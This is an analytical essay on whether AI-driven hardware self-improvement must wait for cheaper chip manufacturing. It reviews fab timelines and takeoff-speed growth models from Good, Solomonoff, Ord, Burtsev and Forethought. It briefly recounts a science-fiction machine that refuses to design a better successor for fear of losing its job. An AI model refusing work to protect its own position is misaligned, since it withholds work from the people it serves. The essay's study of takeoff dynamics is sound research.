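# Must AI first make chip manufacturing cheaper before AI hardware can improve itself rapidly?

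## What the claim says, and how AI chips come to exist

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help develop better AI systems, which in turn help more. It matters mainly because of takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI would go from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Developers can improve AI through software, meaning a system's algorithms, data and code. They can also give it more compute (computing power, measured in arithmetic operations), which requires better chips or more of them.

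Some people argue that AI hardware can't improve itself rapidly until AI has improved manufacturing economics, meaning the money, time and capital needed to turn a finished design into working chips. An AI system might design an excellent chip, but somebody still has to make it, in a plant that costs billions of dollars and takes years to build. If they are right, that is reassuring, because falling chipmaking costs and better-performing factories would give outsiders some warning before a rapid takeoff.

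### Good's argument and the missing step

The statistician I. J. Good set out the classic case for runaway self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that this would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion.

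The inference leaves out manufacturing. If design is intellectual work, the machine can design a better one, but somebody still has to build it. Good reckoned that a hundred billion dollars might pay for simulating all the neurons of a human brain, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. He guessed that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, twice the cost might buy an ultraintelligent one. These estimates cover only the first machine, and about its successors he wrote only that ultraintelligent machines would design them. He came closest to addressing manufacturing when he discussed a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job. He answered that such a machine could still improve itself gradually "by acquiring new equipment", but he did not say who would make the equipment.

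A better design does not always require new hardware. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be an artificial neural network and thought much would depend on choosing its parameters correctly, so some improvements could run on existing equipment. The gap in his argument appears when an improvement needs new physical parts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, noted in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that many people had since questioned Good's certainty. He recast the question as one about growth rates, asking how much a mind gains from the cognitive work it reinvests in itself.

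The manufacturing objection appeared early in online forum discussion around the *Interview Series On Risks From AI*, for which Alexander Kruel began interviewing researchers in 2011. A sceptic there argued that a self-improving system has to build hardware as well as design it. As long as people do the building, each round of hardware improvement takes years, and the rest of the world improves in the meantime. Replacing those people would, in the sceptic's view, require much more than an automated chip plant, because the factory would have to make many things besides chips, including flexible robots that did not then exist. The sceptic also doubted that a merely superhuman system would get all the details right without serious mistakes.

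Another participant replied that the early rounds would probably be software improvements, and that hardware could wait until the system was clever enough to find such work easy. The sceptic's answer was that software gains stop once they have used up what the hardware can do, and that nobody knew how far away that point was. (Others have since suggested that a superintelligence could bypass the chip industry altogether, by way of biotechnology or nanotechnology. Critics respond that this is the very assertion for which they want evidence.)

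The sceptic was right that somebody must build each new generation of hardware, but that doesn't mean building must become cheaper. Existing factories turn new designs into chips every year, whatever their costs, and an AI designer could send its designs to the same factories. How much that would achieve depends on what happens to a design after it leaves the designer.

### From research to a running chip

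Much of the slowest work takes place before anyone designs a particular chip. Manufacturers such as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips under contract, develop a "process", a recipe for making transistors of a certain size. Toolmakers such as ASML in the Netherlands develop the machines that carry it out. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that developing a new process, building the capacity for it and ramping it up now takes five to seven years. The resulting gain is moderate. TSMC expects its A14 process, planned for volume production in 2028, to run 10 to 15% faster than the current 2-nanometre process at the same power, or to use 25 to 30% less power at the same speed.

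Next, firms such as Nvidia, Google and Broadcom design the chip, usually for a process that the manufacturer already has or will soon have. They decide what circuits the chip needs, lay out billions of transistors and check the result in simulation. Design ends with tape-out, when the designer hands the finished layout to the manufacturer. Designing an advanced chip commonly takes more than a year. According to Futurum's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, OpenAI and Broadcom took only nine months from initial design to tape-out for their AI chip Jalapeño, with some help from OpenAI's own models.

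The manufacturer or a specialist supplier then makes the masks. Each mask is a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, and making a full set takes weeks.

The masks go to the fab, a factory that makes chips on wafers, which are silicon discs that each hold many chips. The fab builds up the transistors and wiring layer by layer. For each layer, machines deposit a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive material, project the mask's pattern onto it, and etch away the unwanted parts. For the finest layers, manufacturers use extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which can print much narrower lines because its light has a far shorter wavelength than visible light. ASML is the only company that sells machines for it.

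Cycle time is the time a product takes to pass through a factory, according to the engineering website EmbeddedRelated. For chips, it is the time a wafer spends in the fab, and it is long because there are so many steps. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Process*, a guide from the inspection-software vendor Averroes, puts the count at over 1,000 for an advanced chip. If each step took two hours on average, including waiting, a wafer would spend about twelve weeks in the fab. Three months or more is realistic at the leading edge, however good the chip's design is.

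Yield is the share of chips on a finished wafer that work. Suppose a wafer has room for 60 large AI chips. At a yield of 60% the fab gets 36 good ones, and at 80% it gets 48, a third more from the same silicon and machines in the same twelve weeks. So a fab can make chips cheaper by raising yield, without changing their design. The research group Epoch AI works backwards from the number of AI chips sold, using chip sizes, chips per wafer and yields to estimate how much of the industry's output went into them.

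A chip cut from the wafer can do little without memory, so makers of AI chips place it beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data quickly and come mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Joining these pieces on a common base is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's version, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), is the main one for AI. Epoch AI notes that finished chips usually reach buyers weeks or months after factories make their main parts. Packaging can also limit the supply of finished chips. In July 2026 Wei said on the TSMC call that the company's packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth", and that he welcomed a competitor's technology because it would meet some of the demand.

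Finally, server makers mount the packaged chips on boards and in racks, and cloud companies or AI developers install them in data centres, which need power, cooling and networks. This takes weeks or months if a building is ready, and much longer if not. Wei told the same investors that TSMC checks the progress of the data centres, down to the racks, to make sure its chips won't sit in inventory.

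In total, a new design on an existing process takes a little over a year to become working compute, even at Jalapeño's pace, assuming a fab has room for it. If none does, the wait is much longer. On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up to high volume at good yield. In July, TSMC announced a further $100 billion for Arizona, which Wei thought would pay for four or more plants, including packaging. That averages at most $25 billion per plant.

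Wei has a motive for stressing that there are "no shortcuts", since he used the phrase when analysts asked about would-be competitors. TSMC has sped up some of its own plans. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of the company's October 2026 call, reports that TSMC has brought forward production at its second Arizona fab to the third quarter of 2027. The company also announced an extra 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, with volume production due in the first half of 2028. That is less than two years after the announcement, though preparations may have started earlier. Strong demand therefore seems able to shorten these times somewhat, but nobody in the industry is talking about building fabs in months.

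### Three loops with different delays

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, was published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. It divides the process into three feedback loops, according to what the AI is improving.

In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and code used to build better AI. The main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months. Refining an existing model takes much less time. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design that makes each chip better, without adding chip factories (fabs). Manufacturers must also introduce the new technology into their fabs and then produce a stock of the new chips, which takes many months. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips and fabs, and the delay is building the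 new fabs, which takes years.

Forethought expects the loops to start in that order, and the delays are only part of the reason. Software work is entirely virtual. AI companies can generate the data they need to automate it, can watch their own engineers at work, and have the strongest incentive to start where results come soonest. The thinking in chip research is virtual too, but the tasks are more varied, and much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice at firms that are not AI companies. Chip research also requires physical experiments, which makes it harder to give an AI system automatic feedback. Chip production involves many kinds of physical work across the supply chain, and robotics has advanced relatively slowly compared with other parts of AI.

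The "many months" for chip technology fits a new design for an existing process reasonably well, especially if AI shortens the design stage. It does not fit a new process, for which Wei's figure is five to seven years (though that includes building the capacity). Forethought acknowledges that fabs can often start on a new chip design without delay, whereas a research advance at ASML has to be built into a machine, and the machine installed in a fab, before it affects any chips. Forethought still does not expect the slowest part to determine the overall speed, because developers would automate the quick parts first and the more capable AI that resulted would find ways to shorten the slow ones. That is plausible for research, but much less clear for pouring concrete and tuning a thousand process steps.

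A companion piece, Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025), which its authors label a rough research note, identifies chip design as probably the quickest hardware innovation to adopt. It also raises the possibility that a large, rapid gain in software would cause the other two loops to be automated very suddenly.

This order is nearly the reverse of the one in the claim, which says that manufacturing must improve before rapid hardware improvement can begin. In Forethought's account, factories are transformed last, by AI that may already be very capable. However, chip manufacturing could get cheaper through either of two loops. An AI system that helped TSMC's engineers raise yields would make chips cheaper through research, as part of the chip technology loop, and would not require a new building. Robots that built fabs at half the price would make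 chips cheaper through the chip production loop. The higher yields could come much sooner than the cheaper fabs.

### Four readings of the claim

"Manufacturing must improve first" can describe three different relationships. If a condition is necessary, the result cannot happen without it, so a single case of the result without the condition shows that it isn't necessary. If a condition is sufficient, it guarantees the result. A leading indicator tends to appear before the result and so gives warning of it, but it is neither required for the result nor a guarantee of it.

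Building new fabs is a leading indicator of higher chip output, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Output tends to rise a few years after construction starts. However, TSMC is also raising its 3-nanometre output by converting equipment from its 5-nanometre lines, and a new building without machines, or with a very low yield, adds almost nothing.

It also matters what counts as better hardware. A useful measure is hardware quality: how much compute a dollar of investment in chips buys. Take an imaginary chip that costs $10,000. If a new design does twice the work at the same price, hardware quality doubles. If the old design falls to $5,000, hardware quality doubles as well. Cheaper manufacturing is thus one way to improve hardware, but nothing in the arithmetic makes it the only way or the first. Anyone who says that it must come first is making a claim about engineering and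 economics, and there are at least four such claims, with "fast" meaning well above the pace that human engineers have kept up so far:

- **(a) AI as a whole cannot improve fast until chips are cheaper to make.** This is the strongest version, and it covers software too. If AI can improve itself quickly on the chips that already exist, it is false, whatever happens in the fabs.
- **(b) AI hardware cannot improve fast until chips are cheaper to make.** Rapid software progress would leave this one standing. To refute it, somebody would have to show that better designs, made in unchanged factories at unchanged cost, can raise hardware quality quickly.
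- **(c) Hardware gains can start without cheaper manufacturing, but they cannot keep accelerating.** Here the first few rounds of AI-designed chips go well, and then the limits of the existing processes and the shortage of fabs take over. A burst of good designs would not count against this version. The evidence that matters is how long such gains can last and how quickly each round can follow the one before.
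- **(d) Cheaper manufacturing is not required, but it would be an early sign.** This is a claim about warning only. It could be true even if (a), (b) and (c) are all false, for example if AI systems happened to raise yields a year or two before they designed much better chips. It fails if costs fall too late to warn anyone, or if they fall so often for ordinary reasons that nobody could tell the difference.

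None of the four says that cheaper manufacturing would be sufficient. Chips could become much cheaper to make without any help from AI, because governments subsidised fabs or human engineers raised yields.

How reassuring the original argument is depends on which reading is true. If cheaper chips are necessary for a rapid takeoff, we can rule one out for now whenever manufacturing costs haven't fallen. We can conclude much less if cheaper chips are only an early sign, because a takeoff could happen without the sign appearing.

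## How a hardware feedback loop speeds up, and why production time limits it

Under reading (c), AI designs better chips for a few rounds before factories slow its progress. Whether this happens depends on how much each round speeds up the next. Researchers have modelled this speedup since 1985, but the early models leave out the factories.

### A series that adds up to four years

Moore's law is the observation that engineers fit about twice as many transistors on a chip every two years or so. Computing has become faster and cheaper at a roughly similar rate. Suppose AI systems take over the research that keeps this going, and that they run on the chips they help to improve. Their first doubling of chip speed takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the same amount of research takes them one year. The next doubling takes six months, the one after it three months, and so on:

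2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Each wait takes half the time left before year four, so any number of doublings fits within four years. For any finite speed, the model's chips exceed it before year four. On a graph, the curve of chip speed rises towards a vertical line at year four, which mathematicians call a vertical asymptote or a singularity.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and traces the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. The two-year series comes from a 1996 article by Yudkowsky, which Chalmers quotes. Chalmers distinguishes the speed explosion from Good's intelligence explosion, because machines could become faster without becoming more intelligent.

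The original is less simple. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, drove the loop with the number of AI scientists, whereas the later retellings use their speed. He assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years as long as the community of computer scientists stays the same size. Somebody then spends a steady sum every year on machines that do computer science as well as people do. Let *c* be the size of the whole community, with the human community counting as 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, starting at 1, and let *R* be the yearly spending, in units that would buy a second community at the starting price. Then

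d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*, where *A* = (ln 2)/4

According to the first equation, the community grows as fast as the money buys machines. According to the second, computing gets cheaper faster when more scientists work on it. Together they give

d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*

The *c*² produces the asymptote. Once the community is large, doubling its size roughly quadruples its growth rate, and it passes every finite size by a fixed date. Solomonoff calculated that this would take 4.62 years for *R* = 1, 11.11 years for *R* = 0.1 and 21.51 years for *R* = 0.01, so cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long. His own scenario was *R* = 0.1, with somebody spending $10 million a year at a time when 10,000 machines of human ability cost $100 million.

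He conceded that infinity was "a bit high" and expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He thought the critical assumption was that computing costs would keep falling exponentially, which had so far required radically new technologies such as the transistor and the integrated circuit. But his equations also left out the time it takes to make machines, so money bought working ones immediately.

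In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) examined how strongly knowledge must increase computing power to produce an asymptote, where computing power grows without limit as it approaches a finite date. He first assumed that each added unit of knowledge multiplies computing power, and that computers produce knowledge at a rate proportional to their power. These assumptions produce an asymptote. He then weakened the first assumption, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. The asymptote remains if computing power grows as the square of knowledge, but growth is only exponential if computing power is proportional to knowledge.

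The same test works on the series of waits between generations. Suppose the *n*th generation of machines is *n*² times as fast as the first. The tenth generation is then only 100 times as fast, compared with 512 times if speed doubled each generation. The waits are 2, 2/4, 2/9, 2/16 years and so on, which still add up to about 3.3 years. But if the *n*th generation is only *n* times as fast, the waits are 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 years and so on, and their sum grows without limit.

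Only a fine boundary separates growth that reaches infinity in a finite time from growth that does not. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that if a quantity *x* grows at the rate *x* raised to any power above 1, it has an asymptote at some finite time, however distant. If it grows at the rate *x*(1 + log *x*), it has no asymptote, although it becomes an exponential whose exponent also grows exponentially. If the logarithm is squared, there is an asymptote again.

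Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) imagines Intel's engineers as software running on Intel's own chips, with Moore's law depending on the time they experience. Each doubling of chip speed halves the time to the next, from 18 months to nine and so on. Engineers who only use computers would see a much smaller effect. Yudkowsky guessed that giving Intel's staff computers from ten years in the future would cut an 18-month doubling to perhaps 17 months, though a commenter objected that better computers matter more than that because chip design depends heavily on simulation. The runaway scenario also explicitly assumes something the other models leave unstated, that robotics supplies fast manipulators and sensors that improve along the same curve. If those are the bottleneck, Yudkowsky wrote, the equation should use their rate of progress.

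A fab is largely a building full of manipulators and sensors, so the series that sums to four years assumes that the factory runs twice as fast each time chip speed doubles.

### Generation time

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) works out what happens when parts of the loop do not speed up. He notes that feedback loops in AI come in separate turns, because a better chip or training run must be finished before the next round of research can benefit from it. He calls the time for one turn the generation time, a term borrowed from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

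Let *A*ₙ be the level of the technology after *n* turns and *T*ₙ the time that the *n*th turn takes. Each turn adds an amount that depends on the level already reached, and the date at which the *n*th turn ends is the sum of the generation times so far:

*A*ₙ₊₁ = *A*ₙ + *f*(*A*ₙ)

*t*ₙ = *T*₁ + *T*₂ + … + *T*ₙ

Ord proves that *A* has a vertical asymptote if and only if the sum of the times, *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + …, is finite and the gains add up without limit. The condition on the times is called the "Zeno condition", after Zeno's paradoxes about taking infinitely many steps in a finite time.

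The proof has three cases. If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many turns fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so *A* is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, *A* has a ceiling however many turns there are. If the times have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many turns fit in before some date, and *A* passes every level before then.

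Doing very well on one condition cannot make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, the *n*th turn takes 1/*n* of a year and multiplies *A* by 2 to the power *A*. *A* grows extremely fast but has no asymptote, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite total. In another example, the turns shrink slightly faster, as 1/*n*^1.01, and *A* does have an asymptote, even though each turn adds only 1/*n* to it. An asymptote is therefore impossible if turns cannot be shorter than some minimum.

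The earlier models leave this out because they are continuous. In Solomonoff's equations, every tiny improvement feeds back instantly, which assumes infinitely many turns of the loop in any stretch of time. This is like compounding interest continuously rather than yearly, except that here it makes the result infinite instead of finite.

The theorem also explains why doubling time, which is what people usually quote for chips, is the wrong quantity to watch for an asymptote. It is the generation time divided by the number of doublings in that turn:

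*D*ₙ = *T*ₙ / log₂(*A*ₙ/*A*ₙ₋₁)

Take a loop whose turns always last six months and which adds *A*² each time. Starting from 1, the levels are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. Over those two and a half years the doubling time falls from six months to 17 days, and it would go on falling towards zero. It looks like a process heading for an asymptote. But the turns still take six months each, so there isn't one. Doubling time mixes up how long a turn takes with how much it brings, and the theorem treats these very differently. (For someone who only wants to know how fast chips are improving this year, it remains the better number.)

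### Adding half a year of fabrication

Now split the first two-year turn of the series into 1.5 years of research and 0.5 years of fabrication. Faster machines halve the research time at every turn, but the fabrication time stays the same, because a wafer passes through the fab no faster when a quicker mind has designed the chip. Half a year is a round figure that allows for masks, packaging and installation as well as the time in the fab. The *n*th turn takes

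*T*ₙ = 1.5/2ⁿ⁻¹ + 0.5 years

Over ten doublings, research takes 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 + …, or almost 3 years, and fabrication takes ten times 0.5, or 5 years. The total is about 8 years, compared with just under 4 if both sped up. By the fifth doubling, fabrication takes up 84% of the time needed for each doubling. The pace approaches one doubling every six months, which is four times the starting pace and the limit no matter how fast research becomes.

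Ord describes this pattern in general terms and considers it quite plausible. Growth starts as an exponential at human speed and accelerates while AI shortens the generation time. When the generation time stops falling, growth settles into a faster exponential, then finally flattens as the technology nears its limits. Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. His examples range from seconds, for improving the software wrapped around a model, to decades, for designing a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography.

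Factories may get faster too. The table shows how many years have passed after a given number of doublings. Research time halves with each turn of the loop in all four columns, which differ only in fabrication time.

| Doublings completed | Fabrication time halves every turn | Fabrication always takes 6 months | Fabrication time falls 10% every turn | Fabrication takes 6 months divided by the number of the turn |
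|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 6.3 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 13.0 | 7.4 | 4.8 |
| Vertical asymptote | at 4 years | none | at 8 years | none |

Cutting fabrication time by only 10% per turn is enough to restore the asymptote. The fabrication times of 0.5, 0.45, 0.405 years and so on add up to 5 years, and the research adds 3. This loop would therefore complete infinitely many doublings in eight years, the time ten doublings take with a fixed delay. That would require exceptionally fast factories, since fabrication would have to take about ten weeks by the tenth turn and a single day by the fiftieth.

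The last column has no asymptote, yet after the first turn it stays ahead of the 10% column for about 12,000 doublings. A hundred doublings multiply speed by a million trillion trillion, so physical limits would stop the process long before the 10% column caught up. Over any range that real chips could cover, early cuts in fabrication time matter more than whether the times have a finite sum. Ord acknowledges that his categories describe behaviour at infinity, while a real process will run into finite limits first.

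### Shorter production is not cheaper production

The length of the fixed delay in the example limits the loop, whatever the chips cost. Under reading (c), an asymptote therefore requires production time to shrink towards zero, while lower production costs are neither necessary nor sufficient. This is an inference from Ord's theorem, which has terms for time and gains but none for cost. Ord does not discuss what chips cost to make.

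Production time and cost can easily change independently. A higher yield makes each chip cheaper, but the wafers spend just as long in the fab. A fab that kept spare machines idle so that wafers never had to queue would deliver chips sooner but charge more for them. Sometimes both fall together, as when engineers eliminate a processing step.

Lower chip prices add to the loop's gain. If *A* is hardware quality, halving the price of a chip counts as one doubling, as does making the design twice as good. Solomonoff's *x* likewise rises in the same way whether a designer or a factory makes computing cheaper. In the example, halving the price once saves about one turn, or six months at the settled pace. If prices halved at every turn on top of the design gains, each turn would bring two doublings instead of one. Growth would be much faster but would still have no asymptote.

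The limit in (c) is real, but "manufacturing economics" is too broad a name for it. The term covers money and capital as well as time, and only the time has to improve. Someone who tracked only chip prices could miss factories getting faster, or wrongly conclude that a rise in yield had removed the limit.

### Fast growth from a slow factory

Even the corrected version of (c) is weaker than it sounds, because a fixed production time rules out an asymptote but does not stop growth from accelerating. The loop that adds *A*² every six months accelerates for as long as it runs, passing three million times its starting level in two and a half years. A large gain can also make up for a long turn. A two-year turn that multiplies compute by 16 produces the same growth as four half-year turns that each double it.

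Acceleration therefore stops unless the gain per turn can keep growing. In the worked example, the gain stays at twofold only because the researchers stop work while they wait for their chips. On the fifth turn, they do their research in 34 days, on machines 16 times as fast as the first ones, and then sit idle for six months. In that time they could do enough research for another five doublings. If all of that research went into the next chip, the gain on that turn would be more than thirtyfold instead of twofold.

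That is too generous, for two reasons. Research may get harder as the easy ideas run out, and designers may need to see how one chip performs before they can plan the next. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the first reason with a model of AI research in which new ideas get harder to find as the frontier advances. Each improvement adds to the research workforce only after a fixed delay, during which research continues. The paper proves that any fixed delay, however short, removes the asymptote.

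Even with a production delay, growth is doubly exponential if returns to research are above one, meaning that each doubling of cumulative research input more than doubles the level of the technology. In the long run, each delay period multiplies the logarithm of this level by the returns to research. With returns of 1.386, a value that Li and colleagues use for illustration, and a delay of three months, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. An AI system that had improved tenfold would have improved a hundredfold about six months later, and ten-thousandfold another six months after that. In the same model with no delay, the level reaches infinity in under 17 months.

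A half-year fabrication delay would double the interval to almost 13 months. That is much slower, but still not very reassuring if chip research had returns that high. However, the numbers come from estimates for software, and Li and colleagues say the numbers are not forecasts. The proof also does not cover a system in which some improvements feed back at once while others wait. This gap matters for hardware because a developer can install better software on existing chips long before the next chips arrive.

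Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a similar limit by tracking how much further progress one small improvement causes by the time it has passed through the development cycle into a successor system. His "reproduction number", *R*, compares the strength of this feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. It is similar to the number of people one patient infects. The improvement's effects grow from cycle to cycle if *R* is above one and fade if it is below one. More researchers and compute make the effects grow faster, but only up to a rate of (ln *R*)/*τ*, where *τ* is the delay in the development cycle. At that maximum rate, the effects grow *R*-fold per delay.

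With *R* = 2 and a delay of half a year, they double every six months at best, the pace at which the worked example settled. Halving the delay or raising *R* from 2 to 4 would double that rate. In principle, then, a chip industry that could not shorten production could compensate with more productive research. But in Burtsev's model, *R* falls as a field approaches the limits of its current methods, and the self-amplifying phase ends when *R* drops below one, even if production is as fast as before.

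## What hardware research returns, and whether the growth models need it

How far a chip industry could make up for slow production depends on its returns to research. The example above used a value of 1.386, which came from software. Moore's law is the longest record of research effort and results for hardware. It shows that chip research has become steadily harder, but it also implies returns of about five.

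### Eighteen times as many researchers

Research has diminishing returns if each extra year of work brings a smaller improvement than the last. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured this for various industries, products and firms. They started from an identity:

growth rate of the technology = research productivity × effective number of researchers

If a technology improves at a steady rate while the number of researchers rises, research productivity must have fallen by the same factor.

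For Moore's law, the output is chip density, the number of transistors in a given area. Density grew by about 35% a year, compounded continuously, which doubles it every two years. To measure the input, Bloom and colleagues added up research spending by Intel, Fairchild, National Semiconductor, Texas Instruments, Motorola and more than 25 other firms, according to their slides. Many of these firms also did research on other things, so they counted only a share of the spending, based on the fraction of patents in the semiconductor class. They then divided the result by the wages of skilled workers to get the effective number of researchers.

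Bloom and colleagues found that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The increase varies a good deal with whose research is counted, as the alternative versions in the slides show. The last column below is derived from the others.

| Research counted | Fall in research productivity | Average fall per year | Implied returns to research |
|---|---|---|---|
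| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Narrow count of spending | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| Narrow count, adjusted for conglomerates | 11-fold | 5.6% | 6.3 |
| Broad count, adjusted for conglomerates | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel only | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

Because density grew at a steady pace, research effort must have grown each year by as much as research productivity fell. In the baseline, effort doubled about every ten years and density every two, so each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of density. The Intel row is extreme, probably because the company was three years old in 1971 and its research budget grew from almost nothing. Even in that row, the implied returns are well above one.

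Research productivity can fall 18-fold even when returns are five. Falling productivity means that a fixed number of researchers would have delivered ever slower growth. Returns above one mean that if better chips supplied the researchers, their number would grow faster than the difficulty of the work. Suppose that AI researchers run on the chips they improve, and that their number rises in proportion to chip density. One doubling of cumulative research then gives five doublings of density, and so 32 times as many researchers. The next doubling requires twice as much research as the last, but with 32 times as many researchers it takes a sixteenth of the time (leaving out the time it takes to make the chips). Historically, firms had to hire more engineers because better chips did not produce them.

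Better chips helped the engineers somewhat. Flamm (2018) notes in *Measuring Moore's Law* that cheaper computers lowered the cost of the modelling and engineering behind the next generation of chips, and he calls the process self-reinforcing. A count based on spending and wages misses much of that help, because a dollar spent on computing bought far more in 2010 than in 1975. Some of the five doublings therefore probably came from an older, weaker version of the hardware loop. If so, the returns to the researchers' own work were below five, though it's hard to tell by how much.

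### Density is not cost

The claim about manufacturing is partly about money, and density is a physical measure. Flamm connects the two with another identity:

cost per transistor = processing cost per area of good silicon × silicon area per transistor

Density determines only the area per transistor. The processing cost depends on manufacturing economics, specifically what a fab spends on each wafer and its yield.

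For decades the cost of processing a given area of silicon hardly changed. Each new process raised it, but manufacturers occasionally switched to larger wafers, which brought it back down. Between 1983 and 1998 the cost per square centimetre rose by 5.5% a year, though the cost per area of good silicon rose more slowly because yields improved. Each new process also halved the area of a transistor. With a new process every three years, that made transistors about 21% cheaper each year. When the industry moved to a two-year cycle in the mid-1990s, the rate rose to almost 30%.

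After that, cost followed density somewhat less closely. The industry adopted its current 300-millimetre wafers around 2002, and the 450-millimetre wafers that Intel had expected for its 22-nanometre process never came. Intel's figures show the area per transistor shrinking by an average of 38% with each process from 130 to 22 nanometres, instead of 50%, mainly because the wiring had become more complex. After a 38% shrink, a transistor is cheaper only if the processing cost per unit area has risen by less than about 61%. Flamm also found that the prices of memory chips, contract-made chips and Intel's processors began to fall more slowly, although some of the evidence on Intel points the other way.

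This history gives the manufacturing claim some support. Circuit designers contributed to density, for instance with more compact memory cells, but most of the gain came from new processes, which manufacturers had to install in fabs. The returns of five therefore come mostly from learning to manufacture smaller transistors, and they are little evidence of what a brilliant designer could do with an unchanged factory.

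But manufacturing did not have to become cheaper *first*. The cost of processing silicon rose slowly throughout the best years of Moore's law, several decades in which chips improved very fast. Transistors still became much cheaper, because their density increased faster than the processing cost.

Bloom and colleagues did try a measure closer to cost. One version in their slides replaces density with productivity growth in the chip industry, meaning growth in what the industry produces from given inputs. On that measure, research productivity still fell fivefold, which is less than the 8-fold and 11-fold falls in the table that also use a narrow count of research.

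Cost matters more for the size of the returns. If transistors per dollar double every three years instead of every two, while research effort still doubles every ten, returns fall from about 5 to 3.4. The blog Nintil notes that transistor counts have kept rising exponentially while growth in other measures, such as computations per dollar, has slowed. It concludes that research productivity must be falling on those measures too. By the same reasoning, the density figures overstate how much recent research has lowered the price of computing.

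### An estimate in compute per dollar

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), another rough research note from Forethought, measures the returns directly in compute per dollar and also finds them to be about five. This measure counts anything that makes chips more energy-efficient, cheaper to make or cheaper to run.

Forethought then adjusts this figure of five for the chip technology loop. It measures the return to all research inputs together, including laboratories and equipment. If human thinking accounts for 60% of those inputs, the return to thinking alone is about three. Forethought doubles this to six because better hardware lets developers train more capable models as well as run more copies. It then lowers the estimate to about four because the easiest ideas have already been found, and somewhat further because experts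 think the current kind of chip is near its limits.

The doubling is the step most open to question because it depends on extra training compute continuing to make models better researchers. Without it, the same proportional cut for the loss of easy ideas would leave about two. That is still above one, but the last, unquantified adjustment could remove much of the margin. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate a roughly 65% chance that the chip technology loop can sustain accelerating progress by itself, and a roughly 50% chance that the software loop can. Both estimates exclude regulation and other human obstacles.

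### A growth model with four kinds of work

A return describes the case where AI does all the research in one field. In practice AI will do part of the work in several fields at once, and gains in one will help the others. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) account for this with a semi-endogenous growth model. In such a model, research drives growth but ideas become harder to find, so people can only keep growth steady by adding researchers.

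The calibrated model has four sectors. In each, *f* is the share of tasks that AI does instead of people, from 0 to 1:

- **Software research** (*f*S) makes AI algorithms more efficient.
- **Hardware research** (*f*H) raises hardware quality (compute per dollar).
- **General research** (*f*A) improves the technology that the rest of the economy uses.
- **Production** (*f*Y) covers the goods and services of the whole economy, not only chips.

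The amount of AI labour depends on how good the software is, how much compute a dollar buys and how many dollars the economy has invested in compute. Growth becomes explosive, in the sense of accelerating towards a vertical asymptote, if

*f*S + 5*f*H + 0.53*f*A + *f*Y > 1

To see what the terms mean, suppose AI labour increases by 1%. If AI does half of the tasks in software research, effort there rises by 0.5%. The model puts the returns to software research at one, so software eventually becomes 0.5% better, which amounts to 0.5% more AI labour. If AI also does a tenth of hardware research, effort there rises by 0.1%. With returns of five, hardware quality also rises by 0.5%. Together, the two gains add another 1% to AI labour, which puts this economy exactly on the threshold. If they added more than 1%, each round would add more than the one before. The left side of the condition works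 much like Burtsev's reproduction number.

Production and general research add compute indirectly, by raising output, part of which the economy invests in more compute. If AI does all production tasks, 1% more AI labour leads to 1% more output, and so 1% more compute, once ordinary capital has caught up. General research adds less because its returns are low. With returns of about 0.32, 1% more AI labour makes the whole economy 0.32% more productive, and the extra investment that follows raises the gain in output to 0.53% if labour receives 60% of income (0.32/0.6 = 0.53).

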